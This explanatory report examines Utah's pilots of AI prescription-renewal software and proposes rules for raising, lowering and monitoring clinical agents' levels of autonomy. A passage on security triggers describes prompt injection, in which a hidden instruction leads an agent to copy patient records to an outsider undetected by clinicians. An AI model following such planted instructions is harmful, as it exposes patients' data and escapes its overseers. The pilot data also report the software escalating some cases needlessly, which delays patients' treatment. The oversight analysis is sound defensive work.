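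Accounts of Doctronic's Phase 2 also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases in that phase, whereas the signed agreement calls for physicians to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients. Checking 10% would amount to skipping Level 3 and going to Level 4.

### Patients or prescriptions?

Doctronic's signed agreement requires physicians to approve renewals in advance "for the first 250 patients", counted across all drugs. In January 2026, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would instead review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but under a change to the contract each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own, which is close to the rule Medical Economics reported.

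The count was by patient in the signed agreement but is now by prescription within each medication group. The agreement lets the office's director amend the company's plan in writing, which would explain how the rule could change without a new contract. Moving a group to Phase 2 still requires the office's approval.

The new rule is an improvement. If 12 of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners and physicians had found no errors in them, the true error rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as 22%. With 250 error-free prescriptions in that group, the upper bound falls to 1.2%. The formulary, the pilot's list of permitted drugs, has at least nine classes. If the medication groups follow those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole formulary reaches Phase 2.

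Counting prescriptions can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. In a group such as heart and blood-pressure drugs, 250 prescriptions might therefore come from far fewer than 250 people.

The groups may also be too broad. The formulary puts atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, in the same cardiovascular class as furosemide, which makes the body lose water and potassium. If 240 of the 250 prescriptions were for statins, the group could advance with almost no evidence about furosemide.

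### Doctronic's first results

In its application, Doctronic cited a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results concern diagnosis and treatment planning, whereas renewing a prescription mostly involves finding out what has changed since the drug was prescribed.

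In Phase 1 of the pilot, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription, although some descriptions suggest that the pilot began without physicians. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* claims authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement allows for this later, but the pilot was still in Phase 1 when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in spring 2026, about three months after launch.

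In May, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, these rates work out roughly as follows.

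| | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Software escalated the case | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The six recommendations that physicians did not accept matter most for safety, because in Phase 2 those prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before a physician read them. The nine unnecessary escalations waste time and delay treatment. In the results sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it.

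A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the agreement rate rises from 91% to 97%. Because the second physician reviewed only those cases, this procedure could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had reviewed every proposed renewal and asked for more information as often as the first did, both physicians would have approved only about 85%. The rate can therefore be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on the counting rule. Only 97% would meet Nolla's 95% requirement, and none would meet Legion's. A contract that sets an agreement rate should specify how to count a split decision.

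The physicians who reviewed the cases worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate using only the information the software had gathered, so they might notice a missing potassium result but could not know about a fainting spell the software never asked about.

In its spring update, the office reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and none scored above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and service at any hour, so it had not yet shown that the pilot improves access to care, one of the state's hopes for it.

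Doctronic was still in Phase 1 after seven months, and the state's later FAQ does not report that any medication group has moved beyond it. The parties signed the 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, so about two months of the term passed before the launch in January. On 24 October 2026, the FAQ listed that month as the pilot's end date and said the office had yet to decide whether to continue it. It is therefore unclear whether the state renewed the agreement. The agreement allows one extension, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the term ended, although the state's current rules allow two.

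### What the thresholds can show

If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the 3/n rule described earlier gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the true error rate. The table applies this rule to each stage with a known number of cases. It also shows how many disagreements each agreement rate permits, and how high the true disagreement rate could be if a company only just passed. All the bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

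| Stage | Disagreements permitted | Highest plausible disagreement rate after a bare pass | Highest plausible rate of serious error if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, first 250 | No limit set | – | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, next 1,000 | No limit set | – | 0.3% |
| Legion, first 250 | 4 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Legion, next 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Nolla, first 100 | 5 | 10.2% | 3% |
| Nolla, next 500 | 25 | 6.9% | 0.6% |

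Legion's two tests together screen out weaker software much better than the first does alone. Software with a true physician agreement rate of 97% has about a 13% chance of passing the first test, but almost no chance of passing the second. Even good software, with a true rate of 99%, would fail the first test about 11% of the time. If Legion is allowed to start again after failing, the state should count every attempt.

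Doctronic's agreement lists measures, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing result for them. According to the office's FAQ, a tool generally "has to meet a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring. Without a number in the agreement, the decision to advance Doctronic depends on the office's judgement at the time. This lets the office consider how serious the disagreements are, but makes its decision harder for outsiders to check.

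Even the full sequence of stages cannot rule out rare harm. If Doctronic or Legion completed 1,250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 1 in 400. At 200 renewals a day, that rate would produce a serious error about every two days, when physicians would no longer be reading most cases.

Monthly sampling offers limited protection against such errors. In a hypothetical month with 1,000 renewals, 10 of them seriously wrong, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Doctronic's agreement allows either sampling rate. Sampling a percentage also works poorly for a small pilot, since 10% of 50 patients is only five cases. Requiring a minimum number of reviewed cases per month would avoid this.

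### Why acne care has a lower bar

Unlike Legion's software, Nolla's can diagnose a patient and start a drug. In its FAQ, the office promises "heightened regulatory scrutiny" for pilots like Nolla's because starting treatment carries more clinical responsibility. Yet Nolla needs only 95% agreement, while Legion needs more than 98% and then more than 99%.

Part of the difference arises because the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Nolla may prescribe only first-line skin treatments, such as azelaic acid, and a patient whose skin becomes sore can usually stop using the cream. A wrong psychiatric renewal can be much more serious. For example, according to the office's policy memorandum, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient taking a common type of antidepressant.

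The tasks also produce different kinds of disagreement. A renewal is close to a yes-or-no decision, and the answer for most stable patients should be yes. In acne care, two physicians may reasonably choose different creams. If Nolla's two reviewers disagreed in 6% of cases, no software could agree with both more than 94% of the time. A 98% agreement requirement might then test whether the software shares a physician's habits more than whether it is safe.

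Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is more important than its agreement rate, because a single agreement rate counts all errors equally. Treating a pregnant patient by mistake is worse than choosing the second-best cream. Judging the two kinds of error separately is better than requiring a higher agreement rate.

However, the ban is difficult to test on 100 patients, because most of them will have no hard-stop condition. If 10 of them do and the software catches all 10, it could still miss as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. The FAQ refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot may move to retrospective review, but 100 patients could reach that total only if each physician's review counts as a separate case. Nolla could get much stronger evidence by adding several hundred simulated patients with hard-stop conditions.

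### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members objected that the state had not consulted them first. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

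The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, and argued that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. It also cited the software's questions about side effects and interactions, and the requirement that patients see a clinician regularly. It reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The board has since set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office.

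The reply addresses the objection only for Phase 1. If every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, Phases 2 and 3 are unacceptable however well Phase 1 goes. In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raised a similar objection, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

The dispute is partly about whether to compare the software with ideal care or with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose ordinary practice in its May memorandum, arguing that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, from the pharmacy's own records without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office acknowledged that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review refills are limited. It also accepted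 that a pharmacist who knows the patient, or an emergency doctor who can examine them, has information that a text conversation does not provide. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics pointed out that a pharmacist refilling lisinopril can measure the patient's blood pressure, which Doctronic's software can't do.

The memorandum also considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. The company checks a photograph of the medicine label against a national dispensing database, which lacks laboratory results and clinic notes. The office considered three options:

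- require the record or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal;
- recommend both, and record why a patient declines;
- leave the pilot unchanged.

It chose the second, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict requirement could exclude many of them.

The office's other main argument, which is less convincing, was that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the signed formulary includes lisinopril, metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, all of which doctors normally monitor with blood tests. In the British study described earlier, most patients who started spironolactone or a related drug had no blood test within two weeks. The memorandum itself proposes a blood test for patients renewing chlorthalidone, another drug on the list.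 The board's concern about missing information is therefore stronger than the office acknowledged.

The office was stricter about liability. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. According to the programme's FAQ, participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

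Doctronic may benefit from escalating fewer requests, although the FAQ also claims that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". Medical Economics reported that Doctronic offers a free video visit with a physician to patients whose requests the software does not clear, so each unnecessary escalation could take up a physician's time at the company's expense. The state should therefore watch for a falling escalation rate even when agreement remains high.

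### Changes by October 2026

By October, the programme had grown beyond technology companies. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had also signed agreements. Health systems could fill some gaps in the Doctronic pilot because they hold their own patients' laboratory results and clinic notes. They also treat many of the same people later, so they are more likely to discover harm that a patient never reports.

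The state has also given outside evaluators a larger role. Third parties approved by the office will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. In the care pathway pilots, auditing firms and academic health organisations examine de-identified decision logs and test the safeguards. This is better than relying on a company's own physicians to assess its software, provided the evaluators can see enough of the record to find what the software missed.

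A third change is a list of drugs ranked by risk. In its May memorandum, the office had already proposed stricter rules for some drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping, the software would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each renewal, and would send any case with a positive answer to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, patients would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would review them twice a year after that. The software could not renew short courses of steroids.

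Doctronic's formulary no longer includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the memorandum recommended removing, or butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The FAQ lists only these removals and the new rule for medication groups as contract changes, so it does not confirm that the stricter checks for blood thinners are in force.

Ranking drugs by risk would be most useful if the promotion thresholds depended on the ranking. Under the current rule, a group of blood thinners and a group of vitamins both advance after 250 prescriptions. An error rate of 1.2% may be tolerable for folic acid, but an error with apixaban could give another month's supply to a patient with signs of internal bleeding.

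## Lowering or withdrawing a level

Utah's contracts set out how an agent can move to lighter review. Any organisation that promotes an agent also needs rules for moving it back, because the evidence for the promotion concerned one version, one action and one setting, and all three can change. An agent's performance can also decline without causing a reportable incident, which Yang and colleagues call silent failure. Clinicians can recognise a single absurd recommendation at the bedside, but *Augmentation or erosion* describes a sepsis model whose risk estimates had become unreliable across whole groups of patients without anyone detecting it in routine use.

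Lowering a level should require less proof than raising one, because demoting a sound agent takes up clinicians' time and makes some patients wait longer, while leaving a faulty agent in place means patients keep getting wrong prescriptions. One person should therefore be able to lower a level on suspicion, but restoring it should require a committee and new data. Where delaying an action is dangerous, however, demotion also requires a reviewer who can respond in time.

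### Six triggers

The table suggests a default response to each trigger for a renewal agent at Level 3 or 4.

| Trigger | What to measure | Who decides | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Any serious harm or near miss the agent may have contributed to | Senior clinician on duty pauses; safety committee decides on restart | Stop that action wherever the same version runs |
| Falling agreement rate | Errors and disagreements among reviewed cases, against an alarm set in advance | The agent's owner | Drop one level |
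| Change in patients or guidelines | Share of patients unlike those in the tests; date of each guideline the agent follows | Clinical lead for that condition | Drop the affected group to Level 2, or stop the affected drug |
| New model version | Version number; changed answers on a fixed set of cases | AI committee | Drop to Level 2 until the new version passes its retest |
| Security weakness | Unexpected logins, data requests or instructions | Head of information security | Stop, and cancel the agent's login |
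| Loss of reviewing staff | Share of reviews finished on time; minutes per case | Clinic manager | Cut the caseload, or stop |

The agent should stop after a single serious incident while the cause is investigated, because nobody can tell on the first day whether it will recur. The incident may be bad luck. A hospital that accepts a rate of 1 in 10,000 should expect about one serious incident a year from an agent that handles 12,000 renewals a year. But if the agent renewed a drug after reading another patient's potassium result, it could do the same the next day, and it should stay off until the maker has fixed the fault.

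An agreement rate can fall because a stricter doctor has joined the reviewers. The owner should still lower the level first, then ask a second clinician to judge the disputed cases without knowing which decision was the agent's. A rate that climbs towards 100% while reviewers spend less time on each case is also a warning, because they may have stopped reading the cases.

A change in guidelines can immediately make an unchanged agent wrong. When the London hospitals lowered their threshold for intravenous potassium, an agent still using the old threshold would have kept treating patients who no longer qualified. Only its potassium orders would have needed to stop, and authorising each action separately makes that possible.

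A security weakness calls for shutting the agent down completely, because having a clinician approve its orders doesn't contain the weakness. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a message or document and the agent follows it. A doctor who checks every prescription would not see the agent copying records to an outsider. Prakash and colleagues list prompt injection, misuse of tools and abuse of privileges among the risks to agents, and their framework links shutting down an agent to cancelling its login.

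They also describe permissions that persist after the original use has ended. Permissions can persist after a demotion too. If the hospital lowers the renewal agent to Level 1 in the register but leaves its login able to send orders, the risk is unchanged.

When reviewers leave, lowering the agent's level makes the shortage worse, because approving every case takes the remaining reviewers more time than reading a sample. The hospital has to give the agent fewer cases or switch it off instead.

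### When the model changes

Companies that sell agents often rent the underlying language model from another company. If the model's owner revises it, or retires it and forces a move to its successor, the agent may question patients differently even though the hospital has changed nothing. The seller can cause the same effect by rewriting the agent's instructions.

For medical devices, American regulation has a partial answer in the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and can later make them without a new application for each. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain three parts. For a renewal agent they might look like this:

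1. **The planned modifications.** The maker will replace the language model with its successor up to twice a year, without adding drugs.
2. **The methods for developing, validating and introducing them.** Each new version must handle 2,000 stored cases, including 300 that it must escalate, and pass only if it escalates all 300. It then starts in one clinic.
3. **An assessment of their impact.** The new model might ask fewer follow-up questions and miss a symptom, so testers will compare the conversations as well as the decisions.

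The example is invented, and the FDA might well refuse a plan broad enough to cover replacing the whole model. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new submission. Yang and colleagues regard the plans as an important advance but think they suit planned, bounded changes better than unexpected changes in how systems built on general-purpose models behave. That seems right, because a maker can promise to test a successor model but can't describe how it will behave before it exists.

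The plans also cover only devices that go through FDA review, which Utah's renewal software has not done. A hospital can get similar protection by contract, which should require the seller to keep the model version fixed, give notice of any change, and keep the old version available in case the hospital needs to go back to it. The hospital should also run its own checks, for example by repeating the same 200 test cases every night. A language model's answers vary a little from run to run, so one or two changes may mean nothing. If 12 answers change on the same night, someone should pause the agent and call the seller.

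To retest an agent without repeating the whole first validation, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recent cases and have clinicians judge only the cases where the decisions differ. If there are 20, reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 40 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. Any error that only the new version makes must be among those 20. If clinicians find no new serious errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the rate of such errors.

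But stored cases contain the answers patients gave to the old version's questions, so the comparison can't show what the new version would have failed to ask. A bound of 0.3% also allows up to three new serious errors a month in a clinic that handles 1,000 renewals a month. The new version should therefore spend a period at Level 2 with live patients, then at Level 3, before it returns to sampled review.

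Retesting every minor patch this way could lead hospitals to postpone security fixes, but a vendor calling a change "minor" is a poor reason to skip the test. The agent could keep its level if repeated runs on the 1,000 cases show no more differences between the old and new versions than between runs of the old version, and if the update doesn't change the questions it asks patients. Hospitals can install an urgent security fix at once, with the agent at Level 2 until the comparison is done.

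### How long a rise in errors goes unnoticed

Suppose an agent at Level 4 handles 1,000 renewals a month, clinicians review a random 10%, and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The average number of errors in the monthly sample of 100 cases then rises from one to three. But a sample will sometimes contain three errors by chance when the error rate is still 1%, so the hospital has to choose how many errors should trigger an alert.

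If d is the chance that one month's sample raises the alarm, the chance that the rise goes unnoticed for m months is (1 − d)ᵐ, and the average wait for an alarm is 1/d months. The binomial distribution gives d for each rule.

| Errors in the sample that raise the alarm | False alarms while the rate is still 1% | Chance of an alarm each month at 3% | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance of an alarm |
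|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | One every 13 months | 58% | 1.7 months | 4 months |
| 4 or more | One every 4.5 years | 35% | 2.8 months | 7 months |
| 5 or more | One every 24 years | 18% | 5.5 months | 15 months |

If the alarm is set at four errors, the hospital will more likely than not notice within two months, but it could easily take half a year. The higher error rate adds 20 wrong renewals a month, so on average nearly 60 extra patients would receive one before the hospital notices.

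These figures assume that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch 60%, the error rate appears to rise from 0.6% to 1.8%, and the average wait with the same alarm grows to about nine months.

Keeping a running total helps. Each month the hospital adds the number of errors found and subtracts two, but never lets the total fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches three. A false alarm then occurs about once in 13 years, and the average wait is 3.4 months. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of colonoscopy discussed below, used cumulative summation, a method of this type, to follow doctors' performance over time.

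Reviewing 200 cases a month, with an alarm at six errors, shortens the average wait further, to 1.8 months, and causes slightly fewer false alarms than an alarm at four errors in 100 cases. At Level 3, where clinicians read all 1,000 cases, the monthly count would rise from about 10 errors to 30, and the hospital would almost certainly notice within the first month. Dropping an agent from Level 4 to Level 3 on a weak suspicion is therefore also the quickest way to check whether the suspicion is correct.

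Sampling is too slow to protect patients from a bad update or a changed guideline. Updates and guideline changes have known dates, so the hospital can lower or withdraw the agent's level on those dates without waiting for errors to accumulate.

### Scope creep

Michelle Mello warns of scope creep when vendors change an accepted tool with too little scrutiny. In remarks reported in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she also said that agreeing to one use of AI in health care soon leads to far more of it than anyone envisaged. By then Utah had already approved Legion's psychiatric renewals, and Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming.

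Small extensions get little scrutiny because people compare each one with the last. Suppose a hospital authorises an agent to renew lisinopril for stable adults under 75. The hospital then adds ramipril, a closely related drug, then diuretics taken with either, then patients up to 85, then patients with mild kidney disease. Each request looks like a slight change to a system that is working well. By the end, the agent is renewing two drugs that affect potassium for older patients whose kidneys clear it less well. No committee would have approved that as a first use on the evidence from the original patients.

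Some effects appear only when several extensions are combined. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. Automating renewals for one drug removes one of these occasions. If the agent renews all of a patient's drugs, there may be none left, even if every renewal is correct.

Utah's record is mixed. Legion and the other companies signed separate agreements with their own exclusions, so adding them expanded the programme without extending Doctronic's approval. The known changes to Doctronic's contract mostly made it stricter. But the rule for counting the first 250 cases changed without a new agreement, and the same kind of amendment could loosen a rule.

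A hospital can guard against scope creep by comparing each proposed extension with the last use it examined in full. It can also start every added drug or patient group at Level 2, whatever level the rest of the agent has reached. Authorisations should expire, perhaps after a year, so that someone has to justify the whole list of uses again. These measures slow down sensible extensions, but the Level 2 trial could be short for a drug as similar to lisinopril as ramipril.

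### Taking the work back

Lowering an agent's level requires clinicians with spare time. At two minutes per case, reviewing 10% of 1,000 monthly renewals takes a little over three hours, and reviewing all of them takes 33 hours. If the agent stops and a doctor needs five minutes to handle each request, the work takes 83 hours, about half a full-time post. A clinic that cut this post after reaching Level 4 no longer has the staff to go back, even if its policy allows it.

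Skill may be harder to restore than staff hours. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

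Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

The study was observational, and something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. After AI was introduced, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations that used it, a lower rate than they had achieved without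 it before. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". On their view, doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the job, which is unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish investigators described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

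A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
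| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had made no clear difference to their results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. That would fit the interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists in *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026). Most of the late-career doctors had stopped using the software, and the early-career doctors relied on it most.

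The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others, which resembles a sudden outage. The Norwegian design is closer to a lasting withdrawal, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is permanently removed. However, the Norwegian average over the whole last phase could hide poor performance in the first few weeks.

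Two other studies are reassuring on narrower points. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years and found no decline in detection during examinations without AI, although doctors may simply have improved with time. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports that facilities with the software detected more adenomas than control facilities, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system. The Polish investigators had suspected that the benefit of AI looks larger in trials than it is because doctors in the comparison groups had lost skill by using AI on other days. Separate control facilities make that explanation less likely here, but the comparison doesn't measure what happens when doctors lose the software.

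Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven, even in colonoscopy. These studies tested software that only advises, and the doctor still examined every patient. Under sampled review, most renewals involve no doctor, so doctors would lose much more practice. But a doctor can probably relearn how to renew lisinopril faster than how to spot a flat polyp.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A clinic could handle one day's renewals in 20 by hand, about 50 cases and four hours' work a month. That would keep staff in practice, show how long the work really takes, and supply decisions that the agent had not influenced. The clinic should rotate the task among everyone who might have to take over, including recently qualified doctors, who may never have renewed a prescription without the agent and so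 have no old skill to recover.

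## Criteria for each level and how to combine them

Rules for lowering an authorisation level assume that the starting level was sensible. Thongprayoon and colleagues say that the approval an action needs may vary with clinical context, institutional governance and system maturity, but this doesn't settle how a hospital should combine the three. The action itself comes first, because it determines how much harm an error could do.

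### Sorting actions by risk

Thongprayoon and colleagues divide actions into three groups. An agent may automatically carry out tasks that do not directly alter treatment, such as monitoring laboratory values, finding missing tests and drafting documents. A clinician must confirm steps with moderate consequences, such as adjusting a drug under a guideline or referring the patient to a kidney specialist. The clinician makes decisions such as starting an immunosuppressive drug, and the agent only advises.

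Xu and colleagues use four risk tiers in their survey of healthcare agents. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Tier | What an error does | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| R0, administrative and operational | Disrupts work, or breaches privacy or rules | The agent books the wrong clinic |
| R1, information for patients | Misinforms a patient without directly driving a clinical decision | The agent tells a patient that lisinopril never causes a cough |
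| R2, clinical decision support | Influences a diagnosis or treatment, even if a clinician signs it off | The agent recommends a renewal and omits a high potassium result |
| R3, direct or time-critical action | May cause immediate harm | The agent starts a potassium infusion in the wrong patient |

The worst plausible harm in the intended workflow sets the tier. An agent that usually sends reminders but can also change an infusion is therefore R3.

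The tiers depend on how severe the harm from an error would be and how directly the error would cause it. A lisinopril renewal is R2 if a doctor signs it, but it moves towards R3 if the agent sends it alone. Using the tier to choose the level of review would be circular, because the tier already depends on the review. A hospital can avoid this by rating every action as if nobody were going to check it.

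Xu and colleagues also suggest minimum safeguards for combinations of risk and autonomy. An agent that acts through gates needs restricted access to tools, as well as the rule-based checks and human authorisation already mentioned. An agent that completes tasks alone needs a predefined scope, real-time supervision with an immediate stop, full logs and regular safety evaluation. They found no fully autonomous system in the studies they reviewed. Their table lists full autonomy only for R2 and R3, so it gives no minimum safeguards for an agent that books appointments alone, although hospitals are likely to allow that kind of agent first.

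Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, explain why autonomy and impact need separate ratings. Summarising a document for staff and explaining a consent form to a volunteer are both administrative support that gives an AI system little autonomy, but a mistake in explaining the form could lead someone to join a trial they have misunderstood. Wójcik and colleagues therefore set the strictness of governance by the combination of autonomy and impact. They wrote for clinical trial sites and describe their framework as unvalidated, but the principle applies equally well to treatment.

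The same action can also become riskier as the patient's condition changes. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* treats scheduling a follow-up visit as usually low risk, but higher risk if the patient has recently had low blood pressure, worsening kidney results or severe symptoms. An appointment next week may be the wrong response for such a patient, even if the agent books it correctly.

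### The regulators' grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary international group, has drawn up a similar grid. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software by the state of the patient's condition and by how much the software's output matters to the decision. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* gives the resulting categories, from I (lowest) to IV.

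| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that drives management guides the next test or treatment. An agent that starts antibiotics for a patient in septic shock would be in category IV. One that renews a lisinopril prescription would be in category III if high blood pressure counts as a serious condition, and category II if it doesn't.

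IMDRF did not design the grid to set levels of human review. It says the grid is not a regulatory classification and does not cover software that controls a hardware device, such as an infusion pump. The 2014 document also lists other influences on safety, including whether the user can detect a wrong output and how much clinical evidence exists, but neither changes the category. Thorough testing would therefore not move an agent to a different square.

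A later document, IMDRF (2025), adds several of the missing features. Developers should describe how autonomous the software is, who uses it and where, and, when relevant, whether the place is rural or isolated. The document defines risk in the usual way for device safety, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It also counts indirect harm from late or missing information, so an agent can do harm without taking any action, for example by failing to notice an overdue blood test.

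### Three ways to combine the factors

After rating the action, a hospital still has to weigh the setting, its governance and the agent's maturity. It could add up points for each factor, let the weakest one set the limit, or calculate the expected harm.

*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-assisted psychotherapy in virtual reality, scores seven factors from 0 to 3, including clinical risk, autonomy, staff skills and resources. A total of 14 or more calls for the most oversight, and 7 or less for the least. Suppose the software decides by itself when a patient at risk of suicide faces the next distressing scene. That scores 3 for risk and 3 for autonomy. If the clinic is running a small pilot with limited personal data, trained staff and a good budget, the total could be only 8, which puts the software in the middle tier. *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance* also combines several dimensions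 of risk into one number, which it converts into five tiers of oversight.

The weakest-factor rule has a precedent in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomy Education*, where the highest-risk criterion that a use triggers determines its provisional tier. The paper calls this a conservative design rule and says nobody has calibrated its tiers against data. Wójcik and colleagues apply similar logic to promotion by keeping a tool at its current stage until it meets the conditions for the next.

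Suppose a university hospital wants to use a new version of a renewal agent. It rates each factor by the highest level that factor alone could justify. The figures are invented.

| Factor | What the hospital finds | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|
| Care setting | Stable outpatients with full records, easy to reach | 4 |
| Institutional governance | Staff passed every audit and stop drill | 5 |
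| System maturity | New version, no cases handled | 0 |
| **Result of a points total** | 9 out of 15, an average of 3 | **3** |
| **Result of the weakest-factor rule** | Maturity sets the limit | **0** |

The points total would allow the agent to send prescriptions before a clinician had read them, although nobody knows how often it is wrong. Good governance would help the hospital notice errors sooner, but the hospital would still be learning the error rate from patients who had already received wrong prescriptions.

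Giving maturity more weight does not solve the problem. The average would fall below 1 only if maturity counted more than seven times as much as each other factor. With a weight of seven, a well-tested agent in the same clinic would average more than 4 even if the hospital's governance scored 0 and nobody could switch the agent off. Any particular weight would also be hard to justify. Wójcik and colleagues weighted the four parts of their evidence score equally because they had no data to support other weights.

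An expected-harm calculation avoids arbitrary points, and it is the only one of the three methods that counts the harm of waiting. But it needs an error rate. Suppose the vendor claims 1%, and the hospital has seen 30 clean cases in silent running, which leaves a true rate as high as about 10% plausible. The earlier approval model, with its original values for the other figures, gives these losses per case:

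| Error rate used | Approval before action | Review after action |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's claim, 1% | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Upper bound from 30 cases, 10% | 4.50 | 5.20 |

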